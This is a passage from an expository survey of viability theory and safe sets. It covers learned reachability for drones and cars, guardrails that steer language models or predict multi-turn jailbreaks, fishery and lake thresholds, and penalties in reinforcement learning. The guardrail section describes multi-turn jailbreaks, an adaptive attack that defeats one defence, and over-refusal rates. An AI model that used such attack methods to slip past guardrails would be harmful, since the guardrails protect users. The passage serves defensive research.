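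*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drops the discount. It divides the horizon into time slices and works backwards from the deadline. In each slice, the new estimate is a weighted average of the known value in the later slice and the value of a nearby state in the current slice, capped by the margin l. Including the known value gives the calculation a single solution. Each round halves the remaining error if the time step equals the step along the motion, but removes only about 9% of it if the step along the motion is ten times smaller.

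As both steps shrink, the exact solution converges to the true value function. The network that stores it adds errors, so Lee and colleagues also estimate V by simulating the system with the current controller and train on the lower of the two estimates.

They tested the method on a drone that moves vertically, a quadrotor with 13 variables and a system with 40. Their tests also show why the usual measure of accuracy, the share of states classified correctly, can mislead. The barge in the river made only a small triangle of water unsafe, so a network that missed the triangle would be right about nearly the whole river. A ship that relied on that network could still hit the barge. Directly measuring the position of the safe region's edge revealed errors of this kind that did not show up in the share of correct states.

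### Checking a learned set

An engineer can test a learned set by drawing random states from it, running the controller from each, and counting the failures. If 13,809 independent runs all succeed, the engineer can be 99.9999% confident that fewer than one in a thousand states in the set lead to failure. The number of runs needed for this guarantee does not depend on the number of state variables, so it is the same for three variables as for 72.

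The guarantee holds on average over the states that the engineer sampled. A safety filter that intervenes only at the edge of the learned set lets the machine drift to where that set is most likely to be wrong, so the machine may reach bad states much more often than once in a thousand. The runs also have to end, so the guarantee covers survival for only a few seconds or minutes.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use sampling to certify a deliberately small safe set in advance. While the machine is running, the system checks the area around its current state more closely and recovers safe states that the first calculation excluded. It then uses either the learned controller or a model-based one, depending on the result. In simulated races, this made drones reach their goals safely more often.

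The methods make different trades between size and certainty:

| Work | Most state variables | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Monnet and colleagues | 2 | certain, with inner and outer limits on the kernel |
| Tabbara and colleagues | 5, but with only 11.5% classified | certain for the time-stepped model |
| Givens and colleagues | 13 | certain only if the error bound holds at every state |
| Lee and colleagues | 40 | convergence of the exact scheme, before the network's errors |

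The number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty. The system with 40 variables consists of a "publisher" and its "subscribers", and if the subscribers do not affect each other, it is much closer to a collection of small problems than a quadrotor is. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a safety filter for a car that takes more than 16,000 inputs. These inputs are what the car senses, and the car's motion takes only a handful of numbers to describe. The filter worked on tracks not used in training and then on a physical model car.

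A walking robot has many variables that all affect each other, and its equations change abruptly whenever a foot lands or slips. The drones, cars and aircraft in these tests move smoothly, so their results don't show how well the same methods would work on a walking robot.

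## A chatbot's guardrail: safe sets applied to language models

Engineers know a walking robot's equations of motion, but nobody has written comparable equations for a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Several groups have nevertheless treated the growing text as the state of a system and tried to keep it out of a failure set, the set of unacceptable states.

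Their methods are an alternative to ordinary guardrails, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block whatever they classify as unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking is not enough for models that act on a user's behalf, because harm can develop over several steps and doing nothing can also be dangerous.

### A shopping cart with three removals left

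In one of the tests, a shopping agent has to bring a user's cart under $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds five items at $12 and five at $9. Removing all the $12 items leaves $45. If the agent removes one $9 item, the lowest total it can still reach is $48. If it removes two, the lowest is $51, so it can no longer meet the budget, although it has three removals left and the user has not paid for anything.

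An ordinary guardrail checks whether each click is harmful by itself, and neither of the cheap removals is. To block the second removal, a guardrail has to predict that the agent will fail whatever it does next. It also has to supply a better click, because an agent that stops clicking reaches checkout with too much in the cart.

### A car steered by text

Pandya and colleagues tested this idea mostly on a simulated car. They chose driving because they could compute a nearly ideal safety filter for it and compare their own filter with it. They do not recommend that language models drive cars.

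The car moves at 10 m/s along a road with two obstacles. Every half second, the model receives a text description of the surroundings and answers A, B or C to steer right, straight or left. Three numbers describe the car (two for position and one for heading), but the model works from its own representation of the text, which has about 379,000 numbers. The control is the model's answer. The failure set contains the states where the car touches an obstacle or leaves the road, and the margin is the distance to the nearest failure state.

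The guardrail, ReGuard, is a retrained version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The original model scores each possible next token by how likely it is. ReGuard instead gives each token a safety value, like the one a robot's safety critic estimates, and learns these values by trial and error in the simulator. When an answer's value is negative, meaning that every continuation ends in failure, ReGuard replaces it with the answer that has the highest value. Training took 66 hours on one graphics processor, compared with one hour for a network that received the car's three numbers directly.

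The car cannot stop, but it could avoid failure forever by driving in circles, because its turning circle is 24 m across and the road is 60 m wide. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained ReGuard on a capture problem, in which the car must also reach the far end of the road.

When ReGuard chose every answer, the car arrived safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. With the network that had direct access to the car's state, it arrived safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. With OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training and used only minimal reasoning, it arrived in 39.5%.

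### Stopping the simulation is not stopping the car

To compare their guardrail with refusal, Pandya and colleagues built a driving version of Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model. They trained it on 200,000 examples to detect answers that lead to failure at the next step, and it ended the run whenever it detected one. They then tested each guardrail with three open models that did the driving.

The refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because ending a simulation just before a crash does not count as a crash. It got no more cars to the end of the road than the drivers did without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers.

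They also gave the refusing guardrail a recovery driver that had arrived in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but success hardly improved. A car turning as hard as it can moves at most about a metre sideways in half a second, and the obstacles are about 20 m wide, so a warning one step ahead comes too late even for a good driver. This is the paper's best evidence that a guardrail needs prediction as well as a way to recover.

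ReGuard's predictions are far from reliable. It had classified as safe 44% of the answers after which its recovery driving failed. The other two tests add less evidence. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts under budget, while the same model without ReGuard's training kept five, but GPT-4o also kept seven without that training. In the third task, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. But ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so the test measured only whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

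### Pushing the text itself

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies similar methods to what a chatbot writes. The state is the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network, at one layer for the latest token. The control is a small push added to those numbers. The failure set is any text that a classifier rates as more likely than not to be offensive. A second network estimates the lowest margin from the failure set that the rest of the reply will reach. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the method samples random pushes and applies the one with the highest estimate. On average, its warnings came 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. Among prompts that otherwise produced offensive replies, steering made between 54% and 85% of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model.

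*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of state and control, with a barrier function b trained to be positive on activations from safe replies and negative on activations from unsafe ones. It applies the rule from the driver's safety filter, b' ≥ −αb, but only when b is already negative. The rule then requires b to rise, and a larger α requires a faster return to the safe set.

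Tran and colleagues also assume that a push can move the activations in any direction at any speed. A car that could move this way could stop instantly at the wall. Their model has no equivalent of a stopping distance, so the method does not look beyond the next token.

The state can also be a whole conversation. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, study attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They train one network to summarise the conversation after each turn and another to predict whether the next message will lead to an unsafe reply. If so, a filter withholds the message from the chatbot. With GPT-4o, the success rates of three attacks fell from 56–73% to 3–33%. Helpfulness fell from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

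| Work | State | Control | Disturbance | Failure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | the text so far, as the model represents it | the agent's answer | chance events, averaged | bad outcomes in a simulator |
| Karnik and Bansal | activations for the latest token | a push to the activations | none | text that a classifier rates as offensive |
| Tran and colleagues | activations for the latest token | a push to the activations | none | activations like those of replies labelled unsafe |
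| Hu and colleagues | a learned summary of the conversation | withholding a message | the user's next message | replies that a language model judges unsafe |

### When refusing is safe

A chatbot that only writes text can always stop writing. As long as it has not yet written anything harmful, stopping keeps it out of the failure set. Its viability kernel is therefore every state that is not already a failure. Unlike the shopping cart, it is never in a state where failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided.

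So Karnik and Bansal's warning, a negative value, must mean only that the reply will turn offensive if nobody intervenes. They define the value as the best result over all possible pushes, but in practice they estimate it for the text that the model would write without a push. If a negative value meant that every continuation was offensive, steering would be pointless.

Prediction mostly helps a chatbot stay useful. For one model tested, Llama2-7B, the monitor caught 98.5% of unsafe replies but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. About one in ten of that model's replies were unsafe, so 1,000 replies would set off about 98 correct alarms and 225 false ones. A guardrail that refused at every alarm would block more than twice as many harmless replies as harmful ones. With steering, a false alarm only changes some wording. On the full set of prompts, steering raised the share of inoffensive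 replies from 90.1% to 95.9%, and replies stayed almost as relevant to their prompts.

Refusing can also be a poor response in a conversation. One of their prompts comes from a patient who is thinking about self-harm. The steered model asked them why, which is better than the dangerous reply it replaced and probably better than silence. Silence counts as a failure only if the failure set includes harm to the patient.

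### A user without bounds

A chatbot user can type anything, whereas an airliner has a maximum turn rate and brakes have a plausible worst case. Hu and colleagues therefore define a set of all reasonable next messages at each point in a conversation. They prove that the chatbot stays safe if two conditions hold for every message in that set, one about the current turn and one about the next. Nobody can list the whole set, so for training they assume that the messages in their recorded attacks are the most harmful ones possible. A new kind of attack breaks that assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds.

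An outside test suggests that this matters. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran seven multi-turn attacks on a small open model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time. They also tested six existing defences, including Hu and colleagues' barrier filter, and each let through at least 31.4% of attacks on average. The defence they were proposing let through 14.5%, but they had trained it on five of the seven attacks.

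Tran and colleagues found a similar gap in their own method. The nine kinds of attack they used in training succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on average, even when the harmful requests were new. They kept an attack that adapts to the defence out of training, and it succeeded 1.6% of the time on one model and 53% on another.

The model's own behaviour is hard to bound too. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always writes the most likely next token, which makes its output predictable, but many chatbots choose at random among likely tokens. Like the house with unbounded gusts, these chatbots have some chance of ending up almost anywhere, so a guardrail can only keep the probability of failure low.

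None of these groups claims a formal guarantee for the text a user reads. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers activations rather than text and depends on the learned barriers being correct. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, but that ordinary guardrails have none either. They add that engineers can test a learned safe set afterwards, as they do for robots, citing *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). But these tests use random samples, and an attacker looks for the states that such samples are likely to miss.

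### Who decides what counts as failure

Even a perfect value function protects only against the outcomes in its failure set. Karnik and Bansal use a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets to recognise offensive language, so polite instructions for doing something dangerous would probably pass. The same classifier also scores the results, so a steered reply counts as safe whenever the classifier does not flag it. In one of their examples, the steered model avoided a violent passage by inviting the reader to imagine being a snowstorm. They acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm, but say their method works with any classifier.

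The labels are also a problem. Tran and colleagues label whole replies, so every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening sentence that a good reply might share. This seems to do little harm at the steering strength they recommend, because refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most four percentage points on any of their four models. With α a hundred times larger, the adaptive attack's success rate on the smallest model fell from 24.8% to 2.7%, but the model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 29% to 77%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

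Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* that barrier filters let text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, which leaves no room for modelling errors. Their filter keeps a fixed margin between the text and the threshold. They prove this under stated conditions and simulate it on a small model. The margin helps if the classifier's boundary is slightly off, but not with harms the classifier was never trained to recognise.

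Some harms can't be detected in any single reply. *One Turn Too Late*, a paper on hidden intent in long conversations, looks for the earliest turn at which one more answer would give the user enough to do harm. The failure set then has to contain whole conversations, because the reply that makes the harm possible may look as harmless as the others.

Pandya and colleagues avoid the classifier by defining failure as an outcome, such as a collision or an overspent budget. This requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which they acknowledge many tasks lack. A simulator for a shopping cart only has to add up prices, but one for a chatbot that gives medical advice would have to predict what the reader does next. Pandya and colleagues also fix the failure set before training, and leave adapting a guardrail to new limits for future work.

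## A fishery with a minimum catch and a minimum stock: satisficing as a set of thresholds

Most of the guardrails tested on language models had to prevent one kind of failure, but a fishery has at least two conflicting limits. The people who live from it need a minimum catch each year, and the fish need a minimum stock to go on breeding. Managers could require both catch and stock to stay at or above their minimums. If they instead maximised a weighted sum of the two, a large enough catch would make up for almost any loss of fish.

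The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking for an outcome that is good enough. In a 1955 paper he replaced the search for the best outcome with a test that sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In 1956 he applied the idea to an organism with several needs, which can look after all of them without a common scale for comparing them. Krawczyk and Kim (2009), in *Satisficing Solutions to a Monetary Policy Problem*, argue that viability theory is a suitable tool for finding satisficing solutions. Each threshold becomes a constraint, and a situation is acceptable if it meets every constraint at once. Viability theory also requires the thresholds to hold forever.

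### Raising the minimum catch

Let x be the stock, as a fraction of the largest stock the water can support, and h the yearly catch in the same units:

x' = x(1 − x) − h

The term x(1 − x) is the yearly growth. It is small when there are few fish to breed or when the water is nearly full, and it peaks at 0.25 when the stock is 0.5. The managers want a stock of at least 0.3, which is a limit on the state, and a catch of at least c, which is a limit on the control.

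With c = 0.15, a stock at the floor grows by 0.21 a year before the catch, so it recovers even while the fleet takes its minimum catch. Every stock from 0.3 up to 1 is viable.

With c = 0.24, growth equals the minimum catch at stocks of 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4 the stock shrinks even if the fleet takes only the minimum, so only stocks of 0.4 and above are viable. A stock of 0.35, for example, meets both thresholds today but falls to the minimum stock after about two and a half years.

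With c = 0.26, the fleet catches more than the stock can grow back at any size, so no stock level is viable. A full stock still takes almost 25 years to fall to the minimum, and both thresholds are met until then.

| Minimum catch | Viable stocks |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.21 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.24 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.26 | none |

The catch of 0.25 is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest constant catch that a stock can support indefinitely and a traditional target of fisheries management. It leaves no room for error. If managers think the stock is 0.5 when it is 0.45, a constant catch of 0.25 takes it to the floor in 15 years. With a minimum catch of 0.15, the fleet can take 0.15 while the stock is low and more once it has recovered.

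### Anchovy and hake off Peru

At a 2002 summit in Johannesburg, governments encouraged one another to manage ecosystems as wholes and committed to restoring fish stocks to their maximum sustainable yields, which managers usually calculate one species at a time. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2018) defines a yield that takes account of the whole ecosystem. It is a catch of each species that fishers can always take while every stock stays above its minimum level.

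Their example is the sea off Peru, where hake eat anchovy. With y for tonnes of anchovy, z for tonnes of hake, and v and w for the fractions that the fleet takes of each, the stocks a year later are

next y = 2.25y − (2.25/κ)y² − αyz − vy

next z = 0.945z + βyz − wz

The term with κ (about 67 million tonnes) represents crowding among the anchovy. The terms with α and β represent hake eating anchovy and growing as a result. De Lara and colleagues fitted the five parameters to the stocks and catches of 1971 to 1981. The minimum stocks were 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake.

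At those floors, 7 million tonnes of anchovy would grow to 12.4 million in a year without fishing, after the hake had eaten 1.7 million, leaving a surplus of 5.4 million tonnes. The hake would grow by 28%, a surplus of 56,800 tonnes. De Lara and colleagues found that the ecosystem could have guaranteed these two yields from 1971 onwards. The fleet caught far more in 1971, and the stocks stayed well below the floors for fourteen years.

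The paper compares these yields with maximum sustainable yields only in principle, but its equations can be used to calculate the difference for Peru. The largest constant anchovy catch in the model is about 11.7 million tonnes a year, which is possible only without hake. If the hake stay at their minimum stock, the largest constant catch is about 7.5 million tonnes a year, from an anchovy stock of 15 million tonnes. The guaranteed yield is lower because it has to be sustainable even when both stocks are at their minimums. For the same reason, the guaranteed yield in the one-species fishery is 0.21, while the maximum sustainable yield is 0.25.

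Each species' guaranteed catch also depends on both stock floors. By De Lara and colleagues' formula, doubling the hake floor to 400,000 tonnes would lower the guaranteed anchovy catch by 1.7 million tonnes, if there were enough hake to start with. They note that Peruvian managers usually raise the anchovy floor before an El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that harms anchovy, without explicitly considering lower catches of other species. They argue that managers should set all the floors together.

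The official quotas were 4.25 million tonnes of anchovy and 55,000 of hake for 2006, and 5 million and 35,000 for 2007. De Lara and colleagues take the similarity to their own yields as a sign that the method gives reasonable figures. This is weak evidence, because the quotas applied to a depleted ecosystem some thirty years after the data, and the researchers do not propose their figures for present use. The model also leaves out El Niño and every predator of anchovy except hake. De Lara and colleagues regard the yields as crisis limits rather than catch targets, since a fishery that relies on the full guaranteed yield is close to the edge of its viability kernel.

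### The cost of getting back

Suppose the minimum catch is 0.24 and the stock is 0.35, which is outside the kernel, so the fleet will have to break a threshold sooner or later. If it stops fishing now, the stock reaches 0.4 after 11 weeks, and from then on the fleet can meet both thresholds forever. If it keeps taking the minimum catch, the stock falls below its minimum and does not recover.

In 1997 Luc Doyen and Patrick Saint-Pierre proposed measuring such situations by the time of crisis, the total time a system spends outside its limits. The best policy keeps this time as short as possible, which here means 11 weeks. The measure ignores how far the system goes past a limit. If the fleet cut its catch to 0.15 instead of stopping, the crisis would last about seven months, although the total catch lost would be almost the same.

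Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, built a measure of resilience on this idea and tried it on a model of a polluted lake. Phosphorus from farms makes clear lakes turbid. With P for the phosphorus in the water and L for the yearly input from farms, her equation, for the parameter values she used, is

P' = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

The last term is the phosphorus that the sediments release back into the water, and this release rises steeply as P approaches 1. The constant b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. In her main calculations, the water stays acceptably clear while P is at most 0.5, and the farms are profitable while L is at least 0.1. Farmers can change L by at most 0.1 a year, so they can only reduce inputs gradually.

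Take a lake with b = 0.4, which Martin classes as irreversible. At P = 0.25 and L = 0.5 it meets both limits, but even if the farmers cut their inputs as fast as they can, P passes 0.5 within a year. It peaks at about 0.69 and falls back below the limit after roughly four years of crisis. If the inputs had started at 1, the lake would have become permanently turbid. A lake with b = 0.8 always recovers once the inputs are low.

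Martin assigns each state the lowest cost of returning it to the kernel. The cost is zero inside the kernel, finite where managers can restore the lake before a deadline, and infinite where they cannot. The resilience of a state is the inverse of this cost after the worst disturbance that managers anticipate. In the irreversible lake, P is 0.25 at equilibrium with inputs of 0.1. A spill of up to 0.25 leaves this state in the kernel, so its resilience is infinite. A spill of 0.3 keeps the water above the limit for about half a year, which gives a resilience of about 2. After a spill of more than 0.62, the sediments release enough phosphorus to keep the lake turbid, and the resilience is zero.

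This version of the cost allows the farmers no losses. Martin also tried a second version, a weighted sum of the time above the phosphorus limit and the farmers' losses. The best policy then cuts inputs below 0.1 for a while so that the lake recovers sooner, and the weights determine how far below. The thresholds need no weights as long as all of them can be met, but when they can't, somebody has to decide how much of one loss is worth how much of another.

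Martin considered single disturbances separated by calm, and left out the slow build-up of phosphorus in the sediments. A follow-up study, *Lake eutrophication*, adds the sediments as a third variable and treats some parameters as uncertain. Mathias (2024), in *Using viability theory for managing environmental systems*, asks separately whether a lake that has exceeded its limit can get back below it by a certain date, and whether it can then stay there. To stay there, it has to get back into the kernel, not just the constraint set.

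### Safe, recoverable or lost

A fishery that stays within its limits only because managers hold the fleet back is less secure than one that would stay within them without intervention. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states by what happens if nobody intervenes and by what managers can still achieve if they do. They imagine humanity in a boat that drifts down a river unless someone rows. The river runs through sunny and dark country, and the sunny parts stand for acceptable states.

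Their classes are easy to apply to the fishery. Suppose the fleet takes 0.24 a year if left alone, managers can cut this to 0.15, and the only limit is a minimum stock of 0.3.

| Class | Meaning | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | stays within the limit with no management | above 0.4 |
| Glade | management can bring it to the shelter without breaking the limit | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Dark upstream | outside the limit, but management can bring it to the shelter | 0.184 to 0.3 |
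| Trench | no available management brings it back within the limit | below 0.184 |

If the unmanaged fleet took 0.26, there would be no shelter. Stocks above 0.3 would then belong to what Heitzig and colleagues call a backwater, where the system stays in the desirable region only as long as managers keep intervening. The viability kernel is the same in both cases, since it does not depend on how long they must do so.

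Another class is the eddy, from which a system can return to acceptable states again and again but cannot stay in them. A minimum catch of 0.26 puts the fishery in an eddy if the catch counts as part of the state. The fleet could hold the stock near 0.5 by closing for a little more than one week in every 26 and fishing at a rate of 0.26 a year the rest of the time. The total time of crisis would be infinite, but the fishery would meet both thresholds about 96% of the time.

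The classification also shows choices that a single kernel does not show. From a set of states called a "lake", managers can either stay within the limits forever by constant effort or break them for a while to reach a "shelter", where no effort is needed. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to a carbon-free economy could pose this choice if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off. They think people should settle such dilemmas before optimising anything.

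In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (2017), Kittel, Koch and colleagues redefined the classes using viability theory. The shelters are the viability kernel when the only control is to do nothing, and the states from which managers can reach them form a capture basin. The viability kernel algorithm can then compute most of the classes.

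### Where the value judgements go

Critics of thresholds can fairly say that the important decisions come before the mathematics starts. Somebody chose 0.3 for the fish and 0.15 for the fleet, and different values would have favoured one side or the other. A threshold is also an odd way to judge outcomes, because no increase in the catch can justify a stock of 0.29, yet a stock of 0.9 counts as no better than one of 0.3. That makes sense at a real tipping point, such as the level at which the irreversible lake becomes turbid for good. But with inputs at their minimum, that level is about 0.87, well above the limit of 0.5.

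Maximisers make the same kind of judgement in other places. Suppose the owner of the fishery maximises the total catch over all future years but discounts future catches at a yearly rate δ. The best stock is then the one where an extra fish adds growth at the rate δ, which gives

x = (1 − δ)/2

At a discount rate of 10% the owner keeps a stock of 0.45, and at 50% a stock of 0.25, which is below the floor. The owner can choose a discount rate without considering the fish, but thresholds are at least stated in tonnes of fish or micrograms of phosphorus, which fishers and farmers can argue about.

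Agreeing on the limits is still hard, and Mathias, who applies the theory to French lakes, lists settling them with the people affected as one of its practical problems. Mathematics can help by showing what has to be given up to meet each limit. In the one-species fishery, any stock floor up to 0.5 is compatible with a guaranteed catch of 0.25, if the stock starts high enough. A floor of 0.6 lowers that catch to 0.24, a loss of 4 percent, and a floor of 0.8 lowers it to 0.16, a loss of 36 percent.

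### Thresholds that cannot all hold

Raising the minimum catch by 4%, from 0.25 to 0.26, empties the kernel. Similarly, in the lake with b = 0.4 and inputs of at least 0.1, phosphorus cannot settle below 0.25, so any stricter limit leaves no viable state. Heitzig and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a model of the world's carbon, where requiring slightly more carbon on land than the unmanaged system would settle at removes the shelter. Nobody knows growth rates to within 4%, so a kernel calculated to be large may actually be empty.

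An empty kernel can be the right answer, because no policy can satisfy those thresholds forever. A weighted score would still have produced a best policy, with no sign that the demands were incompatible. The kernel also gives some warning, since its lower edge rises from 0.3 to 0.5 before the kernel disappears. The warning is short because the edge rises faster as the catch approaches 0.25.

Managers then have to relax a requirement. They can lower the catch to 0.25, accept regular closures, or shorten the horizon. If the limits have to hold for only 20 years, a catch of 0.26 is possible from any stock above about 0.62, but the stock may be at its minimum and declining by the end. Simon expected people to lower their aspirations when they could find nothing satisfactory and to raise them when satisfactory options were easy to find. That is sensible for somebody looking for a house, but it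 is risky for a fish stock, because the minimum can't protect the fish if managers lower it whenever the fleet reaches it.

### Choosing between viable policies

With a minimum catch of 0.15, a fleet could fish the stock down to 0.3 and then take 0.21 a year forever. It could also hold the stock at 0.5 and take 0.25 a year. The second policy gives a larger catch and a larger stock, but both are viable, and the thresholds do not rank them. De Lara and colleagues use a policy like the first to prove that their yields are sustainable. It fishes both stocks in their model down to their floors in a single year and keeps them there. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2018) gives the whole range of viable catches for each state, and the manager can choose any of them.

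Krawczyk and Kim see this freedom as an advantage. They studied a central bank that wants to keep inflation and other quantities at acceptable levels, and argue that optimisation suits such problems badly because it suggests a unique best policy where many would do. An earlier version of the study describes an economy moving around a steady state rather than towards it. In a 2007 discussion paper for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, Krawczyk adds that satisficing policies cope better with model errors and imprecisely defined goals. The claim about errors is plausible for an economy well inside its kernel, but not for one at the edge, where a small error can make it impossible to stay within the limits, as it can for a driver on the stopping curve.

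Computing a viability kernel requires exact limits, even when the goal is imprecise. Gunaratna (2015) studied how the choice of limits affects policy in a model of this kind by varying those on the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce.

Managers can rule out the worse of the two fishing policies without any weights, by rejecting a policy whenever another gives at least as much of everything and more of something. But this assumes that more fish is better even above the thresholds, which the thresholds did not state. It also leaves many policies to choose from. Holding the stock at 0.6 with a catch of 0.24 leaves more fish in the sea than holding it at 0.5, but the catch is smaller. To choose between these two, managers need a weight, a further threshold or some other rule. If they keep raising the minimum catch until only one steady catch remains,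 they arrive at 0.25, the maximum sustainable yield, which leaves no room for error.

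## A driver trained by reward: can a limit be rewritten as something to maximise?

The fishery's managers had to set thresholds and then look for a way to choose between viable policies, but many computer scientists would put everything into one score from the start. In reinforcement learning, a controller receives a number called a reward at each step, and researchers often assume that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. If this assumption, called the reward hypothesis, holds for limits too, then viability is a special case of maximisation.

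In one sense, a limit can be rewritten as something to maximise by giving a course a score of 1 if it stays in K forever and 0 if it ever leaves. For a deterministic system, the best available score is then 1 from every state in the viability kernel and 0 from every other state. For the car in front of the wall, the best score is 1 up to the stopping curve and 0 beyond it. Any goal that sorts courses into acceptable and unacceptable ones can be scored this way.

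A controller that learns by trial and error can't use this score, because a safe drive scores 1 only after an infinite time. Engineers usually give a reward of 0 for each safe step and −1 for a crash, and multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. The kernel is then the set of states from which the best possible total is exactly 0. From any other state, the best total is −γⁿ, where n is the largest number of steps the driver can delay the crash.

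The two scores differ for cars that can no longer avoid the wall. For a car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the first score is 0 whatever the driver does. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, the discounted score is −0.86 if the driver cruises and −0.79 if the driver brakes fully, because braking delays the crash. A driver that maximises the discounted score therefore delays the crash as long as possible, which Aubin called a persistent evolution.

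### A budget that must never run out

An optimisation problem can also be rewritten as a problem of staying within limits, as the ship's shortest journey was. Aubin and his co-authors describe many optimal control problems as viability problems "in disguise". *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) takes a similar approach to problems whose costs go on forever.

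Suppose a system has a running cost c, which is never negative, and future costs count less at a rate ρ. Add a budget w to the state:

w' = ρw − c

The budget w works like a bank account that earns interest at the rate ρ and pays the running cost. The only new limit is that w must never fall below zero. Under some technical conditions, the smallest starting budget that lets the enlarged system stay within its limits forever equals the lowest possible discounted cost.

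Suppose heating the house costs one euro for each degree supplied, and the account earns an unrealistic 1% an hour. With 0 °C outside, holding the house at 18 °C costs 1.80 euros an hour, which is the interest on 180 euros. An account with 179 euros earns 1.79 euros in the first hour, so it eventually runs out. If the house starts at 22 °C, about 176.40 euros is enough, because the heater can stay off for the first two hours. The lowest cost from each starting temperature is therefore the smallest balance that never runs out. These balances form the lower edge of a viability kernel, so the kernel algorithm can calculate them.

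Mathematically, then, neither form is more fundamental. Rewriting a cost as a limit adds a variable to the state, which multiplies the memory needed on a grid. To rewrite a limit as a reward, someone has to choose a penalty, which is harder when the driver can earn reward by taking risks.

### How much a crash must cost

Suppose speeding earns the driver 1 now and makes a crash certain later, at a cost of P. A crash n steps away counts as γⁿP, so speeding doesn't pay if P is greater than 1/γⁿ. If speeding earns 1 at every step until the crash, P has to be much larger:

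| Steps until the crash | P needed if speeding pays once | P needed if speeding pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 152 | about 15,100 |

The crash is equally bad in every case, but the penalty has to grow with the delay between the mistake and the crash. On a dry road, a car that passes the stopping curve at 20 m/s hits the wall about 3.3 seconds (33 steps) later, so with γ = 0.99 a penalty of 1.4 outweighs a single gain of 1. On ice that cuts braking to 1 m/s², the delay is about 20 seconds, and with the same γ the penalty has to exceed 7.5.

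*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every policy that maximises the penalised reward avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel. Such a policy also earns as much as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty doesn't affect a safe driver, who never incurs it, but it lowers the value of states outside the kernel. Once all of those states are worth less than every state inside, leaving the kernel is never the best choice.

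The size of the penalty needed depends on the reward for the task. If that reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty is enough. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a reward of 1 for being close to a particular orbit. The reward ignored speed, so a satellite moving too fast to stay in range could still collect it while passing near the orbit. They needed a penalty of 111 to make every doomed state worth less than every safe one.

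Their theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper limit on how long failure can be delayed from any doomed state. The pendulum model of a walking robot violates the second assumption. A robot just past the largest gap it can sustain falls after a few steps, but the fall takes longer the closer the robot is to that edge, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are accurate well inside the kernel but often wrong about how long a real machine can delay failure. That is plausible for a robot on a real floor, where small disturbances soon push it further past the edge.

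The theorem also assumes exact values, but a trained network only approximates them. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works with approximate values, and note that a very large penalty can make a controller explore poorly during training. Designers also often get the reward itself wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

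### A budget for crashes

Reinforcement learning can add limits through a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, such as 1 for each crash, and the aim is to find a policy that maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a set limit.

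Such a budget limits an average, while a viability constraint applies to every state on every drive. A taxi fleet with a budget of one crash per 100,000 trips may accept a guaranteed crash on one trip in 100,000 if the gain is large enough. If the budget is zero, no course may include a crash, and the problem becomes ordinary maximisation inside the viability kernel.

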